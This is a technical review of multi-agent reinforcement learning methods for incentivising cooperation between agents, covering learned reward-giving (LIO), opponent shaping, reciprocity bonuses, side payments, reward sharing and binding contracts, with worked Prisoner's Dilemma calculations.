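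A LASE agent decides what share of its reward to give another agent by comparing how well it did with how well it would have expected to do had the other agent chosen differently. In a two-player dilemma, a partner that cooperates gets a share equal to 1 minus the agent's estimate of how likely the partner was to cooperate, and a partner that defects gets nothing. The agent thus gives a cooperating partner half its reward if it had estimated a 50% chance of cooperation, and a tenth if it had estimated 90%. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents ended up cooperating about 93% of the time.

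The cost cannot drive these gifts to zero, because the agent does not consider the cost when it decides what to give. For the same reason, the formula does not ensure that a gift is large enough to change the partner's behaviour, or that the agent will earn back what it gave.

Altmann and colleagues raise the related problem that LIO learns incentives suited to one scale of reward and may fail when the scale changes. α could contribute to this. In the worked example's Prisoner's Dilemma, dividing every payoff by ten would also divide the gain from cooperation and the highest workable α by ten. At *q* = 0.5, that limit would fall from 0.0012 to 0.00012, so a coefficient of 0.001 that used to work would be too large. Altmann and colleagues did not test whether an α that was too large for the new scale caused the failures they saw.

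DRIVE has agents exchange the differences between their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when one agent defects and the other cooperates, this swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. The amounts exchanged grow and shrink with the rewards, and the method needs no cost coefficient. But it works only if agents follow the procedure and report their rewards truthfully, whereas a LIO agent gives incentives because it has learned that doing so serves its own interests.

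The simplest adaptive scheme for LIO would start with α near zero and raise it to 1 once the recipient cooperates. In the worked example, this would only postpone the collapse. At *q* = 0.9 the limit on α is 0.00009, so the incentives would start to shrink long before α reached 1, and the recipient would slowly return to defecting. The schedule might look successful if training stopped before then.

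Tying α to the recipient's learning rate would be more principled because it would treat slow and fast learners alike. But the incentiviser would have to know that rate, and it would still bear less than the full cost of giving. To keep giving incentives at full cost, it needs to count the benefits of each incentive over many later updates.

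## How can an incentiviser credit benefits that come many updates later?

LIO credits an incentive with its effect after one update of the recipient's policy. To credit later benefits, an incentiviser can calculate the effect of several updates, wait until the recipient has learned and observe the result, or treat the recipient's whole learning history as one long game. The last approach has the best results over long horizons, but researchers have tested it only on agents that influence each other through ordinary actions. We therefore don't know whether an agent trained this way would keep giving incentives if it had to bear their full cost.

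### Differentiating through several updates

Yang and colleagues suggest holding the incentive function fixed while recipients make a series of updates, then differentiating through the whole series, but they did not test this. The later method with a central authority allows several update steps, but its experiments used only one.

The worked example from the previous section shows roughly how much this could help. If the incentiviser gives a reward of 1 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, the recipient does equally well either way, so its probability of cooperating, *q*, stays where it is, say at 0.5. Now suppose the incentiviser gives slightly more than 1 for cooperating, for *M* updates in a row.

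1. Each update raises *q* by the same small amount, so after *k* updates *q* has risen *k* times as far as after one.
2. Over the *M* episodes that follow these updates, the benefit adds up to *M*(*M* + 1)/2 times the benefit of one step.
3. The incentiviser pays the increase in *M* episodes, so this part of the cost is only *M* times as large.
4. As *q* rises, the incentiviser also has to pay for the additional cooperation.

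With *c* = β*Kq*(1 − *q*)², which is about 0.0006 here, the payment grows if

α < *c*(*M* + 1) / (1 + *c*(*M* − 1)/2)

| Updates the incentiviser looks ahead (*M*) | Highest α at which the payment grows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 |
| 3,300 | 1.0 |

Looking 100 updates ahead raises the limit about fifty-fold, but an incentiviser that pays the full cost of its incentives has to look about 3,300 updates ahead. It also has to count its return in every episode up to that point. If it counted only the last episode, the benefit would grow no faster than the cost, and the limit would not rise.

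Each extra update requires a new episode and adds a layer to the calculation. It also adds noise, because the estimated effect of an early incentive has to pass through all the later updates. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta-MAPG, an earlier method that differentiates through a series of updates, handled only 7 updates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper extended a similar method to 100 updates by using exact payoffs and gradients, which few games provide.

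Looking further ahead can also make results worse. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of LOLA agents that looked between 1 and 20 updates ahead. Agents with a short look-ahead cooperated, but those with a long one tried to extort each other, and both ended up with low rewards. Each cooperated just enough that an ordinary learner would eventually accept an unfair split, but its partner was using the same strategy. Adding the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the results. When the agents looked 20 updates ahead, the look-ahead gradient had a weight of only 0.4.

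These LOLA agents could not give each other incentives. A LIO agent's policy learns in the ordinary way, so it may avoid this problem, but two far-sighted incentivisers could still misjudge each other.

### Waiting for the recipient to learn

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler way of looking further ahead in the asymmetric Escape Room. The door agent chose gifts as ordinary actions, but kept its policy fixed for an "epoch" of many episodes while the lever agent learned. It then played some test episodes and learned only from its average extrinsic reward in them.

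This two-timescale agent needs neither derivatives nor a model of its partner. But it gets a single number for a whole epoch of gifts, so it takes many epochs to find out which gifts helped. This made it much slower than LIO, even though it had an easier partner. That partner was a tabular Q-learner, which keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring. Yang and colleagues chose it because epochs would have been impractically long with a slower learner, such as LIO's policy-gradient partner. The method also needs one agent to stay fixed while the other learns, so they consider it suitable only for this asymmetric two-player game.

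The gifts were explicit payments, but the score at the end of an epoch included only extrinsic reward. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn from delayed benefits, but not that it would accept the full cost of producing them.

The one-episode version of LIO described earlier did not observe the recipient's behavior after it updated, and did worse than standard LIO. This comparison supports observing the result of an update, but it gives little evidence about the value of a longer horizon because standard LIO also credits only one update.

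In theory, waiting can make payments worthwhile even when the payer bears their full cost. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies such payments in a setting where users each choose a fixed payment rule for their agent and then leave the agents to learn. The agents are "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least as well as if they had always played their best single action.

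In a Prisoner's Dilemma example from Kolumbus and colleagues, each player gets 1/3 under mutual defection. If player 1's agent offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, player 2's agent learns to cooperate while player 1's agent defects. Player 1 then gets 2 from the game and keeps almost 5/3 after paying, while player 2 gets slightly more than before. They prove that in a broad class of two-player games, at least one player gains by paying.

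However, they consider average payoffs over an unlimited number of rounds, so losses while the recipient is learning eventually have no effect on the average. Their users also know the game when they choose what to pay. An incentive function has to learn the right payment, and its owner may run out of money before it does.

### Treating the recipient's learning as one long episode

Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which treats the partner's learning as a larger game called a meta-game. In each step of the meta-game, the M-FOS agent chooses a policy, plays it for a whole episode of the ordinary game, and receives its return from that episode as its reward. The partner then updates its own policy. The M-FOS agent learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over the partner's entire learning history. If an action makes the partner more cooperative 50 updates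 later, the benefit arrives within the same meta-game, so ordinary reinforcement learning can credit the action for it.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in this report and 100 partner updates in each long episode. M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, and Lu and colleagues suspect this is because it looks only one step ahead. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01, close to full cooperation, after training first with ordinary learners that were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly exploits ordinary learners, but two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

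M-FOS had access to its partner's policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only to past play in the Coin game. Long episodes of the Coin game contained 16 partner updates. Two M-FOS agents scored about 21 each, compared with about 4 for two ordinary learners. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later simplified the design by using one network both to play the game and to shape the partner. The network's memory carries over between episodes.

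These methods need a lot of experience. A batch of training data for M-FOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma covered 4,096 learning histories of 100 updates each, or about 410,000 partner updates, whereas LIO adjusts its incentive function after a single partner update. The M-FOS agent must also be able to restart its partner's learning from scratch repeatedly. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, call this unrealistic when the agents' interests partly conflict, since a partner has no reason to accept the restarts.

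#### Why present returns drown out later ones

Meulemans and colleagues found an error in how M-FOS credits its actions when the partner learns from several games at once, as most learners do. Suppose the partner plays *B* games in parallel and makes one update from all of them. An action in one game has only about 1/*B* of the influence on that update, but the updated policy is then used in all *B* games. The correct credit for an action is therefore

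(1/*B*) · (the agent's remaining return in this game's current episode) + (1/*B*) · (its return in all later episodes, summed over the *B* games)

and the agent adds up the resulting gradients from all the games. M-FOS does not divide the first term by *B*, so it gives present returns *B* times too much weight. The mistake would be especially harmful to payments. A payment is a loss in the present that may bring cooperation later, so an agent using the M-FOS rule would treat it as *B* times too expensive.

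Meulemans and colleagues tested their corrected rule, COALA-PG, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with *B* = 16 and 20 partner updates per long episode. Agents trained with it cooperated with each other, while the same kind of network trained with the M-FOS rule learned to defect. COALA-PG gradients estimated directly from sampled play still had "prohibitively large variance", so Meulemans and colleagues also trained the network to predict future returns and used those predictions to reduce the variance.

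Far-sighted COALA-PG agents ended up defecting when they trained only with each other. They cooperated with each other only if they also trained with ordinary learners, which made up 75% of their partners. Ordinary learners give an agent a reason to influence its partner, and it learns from other far-sighted agents that extortion fails.

Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5×4 grid, where agents can freeze each other for five steps. COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the older rules, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. The ordinary learners in these tests started as copies of the COALA-PG agents, because learning from scratch would have taken them too many episodes.

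With the settings that Meulemans and colleagues list for the Prisoner's Dilemma, COALA-PG trained against ordinary learners for about 123 million episodes of 10 rounds, compared with LIO's 60,000 episodes of 5 rounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to COALA-PG, because its agent learns to deal with many partners and a LIO agent learns with only one. But an incentiviser that paid real money during training could hardly afford the longer schedule.

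#### What would happen if these agents could pay?

A meta-game could include payments without a cost coefficient, because the agent maximises the sum of its returns over many episodes. Each payment would reduce its return in the current episode by the full amount, and any benefit would increase its returns in later episodes. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues tried this. Their agents influenced others only by how they played.

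Although 100 updates were enough for Lu and colleagues, they may be too few for payments. Their ordinary learners had a learning rate of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a thousand times the rate in the worked example. At that rate, the incentiviser in the worked example would recover a slightly larger payment in full after one update, instead of the 820 or so episodes calculated earlier.

Discounting could also be a problem. M-FOS multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for each episode of delay, so even a permanent improvement is worth no more than 100 undiscounted episodes of it. An incentiviser with this discount factor would not make a payment that took 820 episodes to recover its cost, however many future episodes it took into account.

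### Shaping among language-model agents

Marta Emili Garcia Segura and two co-authors extended this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their method, ShapeLLM, uses gemma-2-2b, a small open model, for both players. The shaping agent's prompt contains the players' last moves and a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both cooperated. Its partner sees only the last moves. The partner updates after each of five 20-round episodes, and the shaping agent updates once at the end, using its total reward.

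In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners each averaged 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When a shaping agent replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10. In Stag Hunt, the shaping agent raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. It brought about mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only after the researchers changed its payoffs to make that its best outcome. Its partner then averaged 2.86.

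The researchers also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, but this was not enough for it to shape its partner, which suggests that learning over several partner updates was essential. Training took 200 to 300 epochs on a single graphics processor, a far smaller scale than the COALA-PG experiments, but the horizon was only five updates. The players chose between two actions and could not talk to or pay each other.

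### Getting feedback sooner

Another solution is to give the agent a reason to act now, so that it does not have to wait for its partner to learn. Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, receive a built-in bonus for returning good or bad treatment. Each Reciprocator estimates how much its partner's action changed its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does, and makes the same estimate in the other direction. It keeps a running balance:

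new balance = old balance + partner's effect on the agent − agent's effect on partner

bonus = old balance × agent's effect on partner

The balance is positive if the partner has been helpful, and the agent then gets a bonus for helping it. The agent instead gets a bonus for harming a partner that has been harmful. The partner's helpful actions therefore tend to bring it higher returns, so it learns to repeat them.

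In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.06. In the Coin game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner in the same game, the learner came to prefer its own coins after far fewer episodes than M-FOS needed for training.

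The method needs less data because it does not check whether reciprocating increases the agent's reward. A Reciprocator still maximises its reward within one episode, and Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the bonus by hand. With costly payments, choosing that weight would be difficult in much the same way as choosing α. The agent would stop paying if the weight were too small, and might pay more than it gained if the weight were too large. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only with ordinary actions, and chose it partly to avoid a separate channel for rewards.

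Two 2026 papers use explicit payments without waiting many updates for the benefits to appear. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, a fixed rule sets the payments between learners, so nobody has to predict how a payment will affect later learning. Payments raised total welfare and helped the learners approach equilibrium faster. With 256 players, they increased the running time by only about 5%.

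*History Matters* (2026) uses a binding offer instead. Two Q-learners take turns choosing whether to help each other, and helping slightly lowers the helper's own reward. Without payments, neither ever helps. With payments, the other agent can first offer one unit for help, and after 5,000 training episodes the agents had learned to make the offer and to help in return. Ordinary Q-learning can credit the payment immediately, but only because the contract obliges the recipient to help on the same turn.

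## What is the least an incentiviser has to pay?

LIO's payments are costly partly because recipients learn slowly. Game theorists remove that delay by assuming that players know the payoffs, understand any promise of payment and respond to it at once. The smallest sufficient payment then depends on who pays and who can make binding promises.

### Promises from an outsider

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider that wants to influence a game but cannot change its rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. The outsider can only promise the players payments that depend on what they all do, and the players trust it to pay. It tries to make the action it wants from each player dominant, meaning at least as good as any other action whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The *k* in the title is the amount the outsider actually pays.

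In their example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on a server gets 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If they choose the same server, each gets half as much, 3 or 2. The outsider wants them to use different servers, so it promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now better for user 1 whatever user 2 does (13 against 4 if user 2 chooses fast, 6 against 2 if slow), and the slow server is better for user 2 whatever user 1 does (4 against 3 if user 1 chooses fast, 12 against 6 if slow). So they choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

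Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of any single outcome *z* is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [ *U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) ]

where *U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) is player *i*'s payoff from action *x* when all the others act as the outsider wants. The price is therefore the most that each player could gain by deviating alone, added up over the players. For an equilibrium, that is zero. The outsider still has to make promises for cases where somebody else deviates, but those cases do not arise.

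In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gains 1 by defecting, so the outsider has to pay each player 1 per round to sustain mutual cooperation, or 2 in total. The outsider could promise each player 1 if both cooperate and 1.5 if that player alone cooperates. Cooperating then gives a player 0 when the partner cooperates, the same as defecting, and −1.5 when the partner defects, which is better than the −2 from defecting. When both cooperate, the outsider pays each player 1 and doesn't have to pay the 1.5. The threshold of 1 in LIO's proof comes from the same gain from defecting.

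Both players hunting is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so an incentiviser should be able to get this outcome at no cost. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk version, where hunting alone gives −6 and foraging gives 1, promising 7 to a lone hunter is enough, and the incentiviser pays nothing if both hunt. But this assumes that the players reason from the promise. Two learners that each hunt half the time would leave one hunting alone in half the rounds, so the incentiviser would pay an average of 3.5 per round. If they learned to hunt but each kept foraging 5% of the time to explore, it would still pay about 0.67 per round.

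The outsider also has to see enough to know what to pay for. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a case where the players have private information about which of several games they are playing. To secure an existing equilibrium, the outsider would have to pay player 1 at least 7 more for one action than for the other in one game, and at least 1 less for that same action in another. The outsider sees the same two actions in both games, so no promise can meet both requirements, however large. A learned incentive function has the same limitation if the right payment depends on something its owner cannot observe.

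### Promises between the players

The players can also make promises to each other. If each prisoner promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, their payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives this example with 1 added to every payoff. With promises of 1, cooperating is exactly as good as defecting, and slightly larger promises would make it better. When both players cooperate, each pays 1 and receives 1, so the net cost to each is zero. An outsider would have to spend 2 to get the same behaviour.

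Self-interested players might not choose to make such promises, though. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games where players make binding offers of payment before they act. They found that the result is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and making offers is free.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the efficient outcome remains an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 has promised player 1 a payment of 1 for cooperating, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 can get at least −2 + *p* by defecting, whatever player 1 offers. The two payoffs add up to −4 + *p* + *q*, so player 1 gets at most −2 + *q*, which is never more than −1. Player 1 can already get −1 by making the same promise and cooperating. Neither player can therefore gain by offering something else.

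Geffner and colleagues illustrate how offers can backfire with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 20 only in that case. Swerving would then leave player 1 with −19 if player 2 went straight, so player 1 will go straight whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, player 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls to 2. Like the outsider's promises to the server users, this promise changes behaviour without costing anything, but it makes the group worse off.

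The smallest payment that makes an outcome stable can also leave the recipient worse off than before. In another of Geffner and colleagues' games, both players get 0 if they both choose A. If they both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3, and if their choices differ, both get −2. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets −2 from A and −3 from B, so a promise of 1 is enough to keep player 2 at B. Player 2 then ends up with −2, compared with 0 when both chose A, and would need a payment of more than 3 to be better off than it was then. LIO's lever agent had a similar problem in the asymmetric Escape Room, where it kept pulling the lever even though it was paid less than it lost by pulling it.

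Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to have players make binding promises in rounds, with a small cap on each round, and continue only if everyone agrees. In the example, player 1 could add 1 to its promise in each of six rounds, ending with a payment of 6 that leaves it with 4 and player 2 with 3. If either player departs from the plan, both stop promising and choose A. This threat remains credible because a single round's promise is too small to make A a bad choice for a player whose partner also chooses A.

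They prove that this works for nearly all equilibria of finite games. With a small enough cap, players can reach any division of the highest possible total that gives everyone more than the original equilibrium did. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, and the proof does not guarantee that players will settle on such a plan. Private information can also keep players from reaching the highest total. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives an example where one player knows something the other does not, and proves that both committing to pay nothing is an equilibrium, although the total is below the maximum.

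### Sharing a fixed proportion of reward

Players can avoid setting a price for each action by sharing their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, consider players who sign a binding agreement to keep a proportion *s* of whatever they earn and divide the rest equally among the others. With *n* players, player *i* ends up with

*r*ᵢ′ = *s* *r*ᵢ + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) · Σ *r*ⱼ

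where the sum runs over all the other players. Losses are shared in the same way. The self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains dominant.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. After sharing, the player gains *s* from the first effect and loses 2(1 − *s*) from the second. Defecting stops being worthwhile when

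*s* < 2(1 − *s*), or *s* < 2/3

At two thirds, the players are indifferent, and their payoffs are the same as in the table with mutual promises of 1. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be strictly better, so each player must keep slightly less than two thirds. In their own Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2, and the level is three quarters. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change the level, but the workable range of LIO's cost coefficient changes with the scale of the rewards.

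Adding players usually lowers the level. If a cooperative act still lowers the cooperator's reward by 1 and raises the others' total reward by 2, players who share equally with everyone can keep less than 2/(*n* + 1) of their reward. This limit is half with three players and 18% with ten. With ten players, each one splits the reward it shares nine ways, so a cooperator gets back little of the benefit it created.

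Players can often keep more if they choose whom to share with. Willis and colleagues worked out the best arrangement for four patterns of influence. With the payoffs used here, their approach gives these limits:

| Whom a player's cooperation helps | Share kept with 10 players | As the number of players grows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 18% | Falls towards 0 |
| One neighbour in a ring | 67% | Stays at 67% |
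| Everyone in a ring, near neighbours most | 34% | Falls towards 33% |
| A central player, who in turn helps everyone | 18% | Falls towards 0 |

In a ring, each player helps one neighbour and needs a share only from that neighbour, so the size of the ring makes no difference. Where everyone helps everyone equally, no choice of partners improves on equal sharing. In the last pattern, the central player is the bottleneck because it has to give all the others a reason to cooperate.

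Finding the best arrangement for an arbitrary game takes about three times as long with each added player. Willis and colleagues' program took 86 seconds for 17 players. The players also need a common currency, and they may not want to sign an agreement. In Chicken, for example, a player who expects the other to swerve can do better without one.

Larger games have no payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents (*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, 2025). They first trained agents to be selfish, then had them share increasing amounts of reward until their total reward was no longer statistically worse than the best result. Seven agents could keep between 25% and 29% of their own rewards in Clean Up, a version of Cleanup, and between 29% and 33% in Commons Harvest, where agents can use up the apples for good. After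 training with sharing in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

An agent that keeps 25% gives each of the other six 12.5%, so its own reward counts twice as much to it as another agent's. Guo and colleagues' best compromise in Cleanup had the same two-to-one ratio. That agreement is encouraging because the 2025 estimate is imprecise, resting on five runs per setting and a lenient statistical test. The result at 29% had a *p*-value of 0.06, so the usual cutoff of 0.05 would have put the estimate at 29% or above.

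The estimate also includes the extra reward sharing needed to break selfish habits. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, the agents took longer to learn to cooperate but did so while keeping slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent gains from eating them, and sharing rewards brought no improvement.

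### Contracts that the others can refuse

Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts again tie payments to behaviour, but the recipients must agree to them. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and all the others accept or refuse it before play begins. If anyone refuses, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, they can still take any action, and only their rewards change.

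Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this leads to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one where no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. The result requires that the agents can observe the whole game and that the proposer has a wide enough range of contracts to choose from. It holds because the other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing, and the proposer keeps the rest, so the proposer gains most when the total is as large as possible.

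In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can therefore receive a payment instead of making one. If the other player refuses the contract, both get −2. The proposer can combine the 1.5 penalty for defecting with a signing fee of 1, charged to the other player. Both then cooperate, and the other player ends with −2 while the proposer ends with 0. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, and that limiting transfers could make it fairer but might lower the players' combined payoff. Their theorem also fails if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent may steer the game towards a position where it would gain more by refusing the next offer.

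They tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one, Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind a line of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 for every step it is delayed and each car loses only 1, but a car gains nothing by giving way. The cars would therefore need to be paid to agree to give way, and the ambulance can offer to pay a car for each unit of distance that the car stays behind it.

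With ordinary reinforcement learning, agents used contracts well in the simpler games but less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents in two stages. For most of the training, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts to learn how to act under each one. The researchers then fixed the agents' behaviour in the game while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept.

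With this training, total reward was higher than with gifting or selfish learning in almost every case. It also matched or exceeded the total for a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in the Public Goods game and in two-agent Harvest. The Harvest map has plenty of room for two agents, so there was little conflict, and selfish learners did best. The comparison with gifting was reasonably fair, because gifting agents could generally transfer as much as contracting agents. Gifting agents had a lower limit in Emergency Merge, which improved their results. Christoffersen and colleagues did not compare contracts with LIO.

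### What a binding promise adds

In *K-Implementation*, an outsider can influence behaviour for free by promising payments that never fall due. A LIO agent cannot use such promises. Its recipient finds out about a payment only by receiving it, so an unpaid promise cannot affect what the recipient learns, and the agent has to keep paying until the recipient's behaviour changes.

The benefit also comes sooner with a contract. Once agents know how to respond to contracts, a good proposal changes their behaviour in the same episode, so ordinary reinforcement learning can credit the proposal with the result, as it did with the binding offers in *History Matters*. Agents must still learn, slowly, how to act under many different contracts, but they can do that before anyone has to decide what to offer.

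Committing to a contract also protects the recipient, because the terms stay fixed while it is in force and an agent that expects to lose from it can refuse. LIO gives the recipient neither protection.

These advantages depend on someone enforcing the agreement. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the environment itself made the transfers, so no agent could break a contract. To enforce agreements, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, or agents that can inspect each other's programs. Christoffersen and colleagues also designed the contracts by hand. In Cleanup, the proposer only had to choose a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, whereas a LIO agent has to discover that removing waste is worth paying for.

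## Who pays when several agents would benefit?

When several agents gain from the same good behaviour, each does best if another agent gives up some of its own reward to encourage it. Benefiting from incentives that others provide is called second-order free-riding. The incentives are now the public good, so the agents face the original social dilemma again over who provides them.

In Escape Room(5, 2), two agents hold the lever while the other three leave by the door and receive a reward of 10 each. Giving each lever agent an incentive of 1.1 takes 2.2 in total. If the three door agents split this equally, each gives about 0.73 and keeps 9.27. If one door agent gives the full 2.2, it keeps 7.8 and the other two keep 10. If nobody gives anything, the door stays shut and all three get nothing.

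Suppose the three agents must decide simultaneously whether to promise the whole 2.2. If they all follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to promise about 53% of the time. Each agent then expects 7.8 whether it pays or relies on the other two, because there is a 78% chance that at least one of them pays. The door stays shut in about one round in ten, and each agent averages 7.8, the same as if it had always paid the whole 2.2 alone.

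In Escape Room, an agent that pays alone can still profit, because it gives 2.2 and gets 10 back. This may have helped LIO reach the highest total in its five-agent test, where the cost of giving was also slow to take effect. Free-riding does more damage when no single agent can change the others' behaviour.

### A game where one payer is not enough

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, analysed a public goods game with ten agents. Each can contribute, take part without contributing (defect), or stay out for a fixed reward of 1. A contribution costs 1 and adds 3 to the good, which all participants share equally. Punishers contribute and also give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoffs of defectors.

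Let *S* be the number of agents taking part, *C* the number that contribute (including punishers), *D* the number of defectors and *P* the number of punishers. With the paper's settings, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contribute | 3*C*/*S* − 1 |
| Defect | 3*C*/*S* − 0.2*P* |
| Contribute and punish | 3*C*/*S* − 1 − 0.035*D* |
| Stay out | 1 |

Without punishers, cooperation rises and falls in a cycle. If all ten agents contribute, each gets 2, but a lone defector gets 2.7, so defection spreads. Once most agents defect, staying out of the game is better. When nearly everyone has left, an agent that takes part and contributes alone gets 2, so contributing becomes attractive again. Dong and colleagues trained independent policy-gradient learners on this game, and the mix of strategies followed this cycle in all three runs.

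When all ten take part, defecting gains an agent 0.7, because it saves 1 and gives up its own 0.3 share of the contribution. One punisher takes only 0.2 from each defector, so it takes four to make defection unprofitable. Punishing is cheap, at 0.035 per defector, but contributing without punishing is cheaper still. For any agent, the gradient for punishing minus the gradient for merely contributing is

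−(*k*/*n*) · Σ *d*ⱼ

where *k* is the cost of punishing (0.35), *n* is the number of agents and *d*ⱼ is the probability that agent *j* defects, summed over all the others. The paper's main text omits the division by *n*, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. If the nine others each defect 10% of the time, the difference is about −0.03. It is small, but it is never positive, so punishers gradually turn into plain contributors. Defection then pays again, and from every starting mix the population ends up without stable cooperation.

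Dong and colleagues attribute this to second-order free-riding. But the formula omits what defectors learn from being punished, so its value would be negative even if only the punisher benefited. Gifting fails for the same reason. The formula therefore cannot be used to distinguish free-riding from the problem of delayed credit.

An appendix to the paper lets us separate them. There, each agent looks one learning step ahead, as LIO does, and whether it learns to punish depends on the others' learning rate, β. If every agent contributes half the time and punishes half the time, the gradient for punishing is about 0.63β − 0.16, so agents learn to punish more only if β is above about 0.25. A new contribution adds 3 to the good, but the punisher receives only 0.3 of it. If the punisher received the full 3, the threshold would be about 0.03, so free-riding makes the condition almost nine times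 as strict. Even the lower threshold is well above the learning rates of 0.001 or less in LIO's tests, although those rates applied to network parameters and not directly to probabilities.

### Making similar agents pay alike

To stop free-riding, Dong and colleagues tried punishers that treat contributors who don't punish exactly like defectors. A contributor surrounded by nine such punishers loses 1.8, far more than it saves by not punishing. Populations that start with enough of these punishers keep cooperating, and one of three illustrated runs ended that way. But an agent could still free-ride by punishing defectors and leaving others to punish the contributors who don't.

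The paper's preferred remedy is homophily, the human tendency to associate with similar people. In the ten-agent game, contributors and punishers act alike towards the public good, so the designers push them to punish alike. Whichever of the two groups is smaller converts to the larger one with probability 0.2. For an agent whose neighbours mostly punish, this adds to the gradient difference

2 · 0.2 · min(*x*, *y*)

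where *x* and *y* are the agent's own probabilities of merely contributing and of punishing. At 0.45 each, the push is 0.18, enough to outweigh the −0.03 calculated above. If punishers are the minority, the same rule eliminates them faster. Homophily can therefore preserve punishment that is already common, but cannot start it. Making the conversion more likely enlarges the set of starting mixes that lead to cooperation, but this set levels off at about 40% of all possible mixes.

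For Cleanup and Harvest, Dong and colleagues gave each agent one network for moving and another for incentives. At every step, the second network chooses whether to reward, punish or ignore each of the other agents. The giver loses a tenth of what the recipient gains or loses. They chose this fraction because a larger one stopped agents from giving incentives and a smaller one led them to give too much. Choosing LIO's α poses the same difficulty. A program groups agents by how much they have recently cleaned and harvested, and an extra training term pushes each agent to copy the incentives given by others in its group.

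The paper describes one training run in five-agent Cleanup. After about 2 million steps, one agent had learned to reward cleaners, while two others collected apples and usually gave the cleaners nothing. The group's total reward rose and fell until about 3.3 million steps. By 3.9 million steps, the extra term had led all three harvesters to reward the two agents that cleaned.

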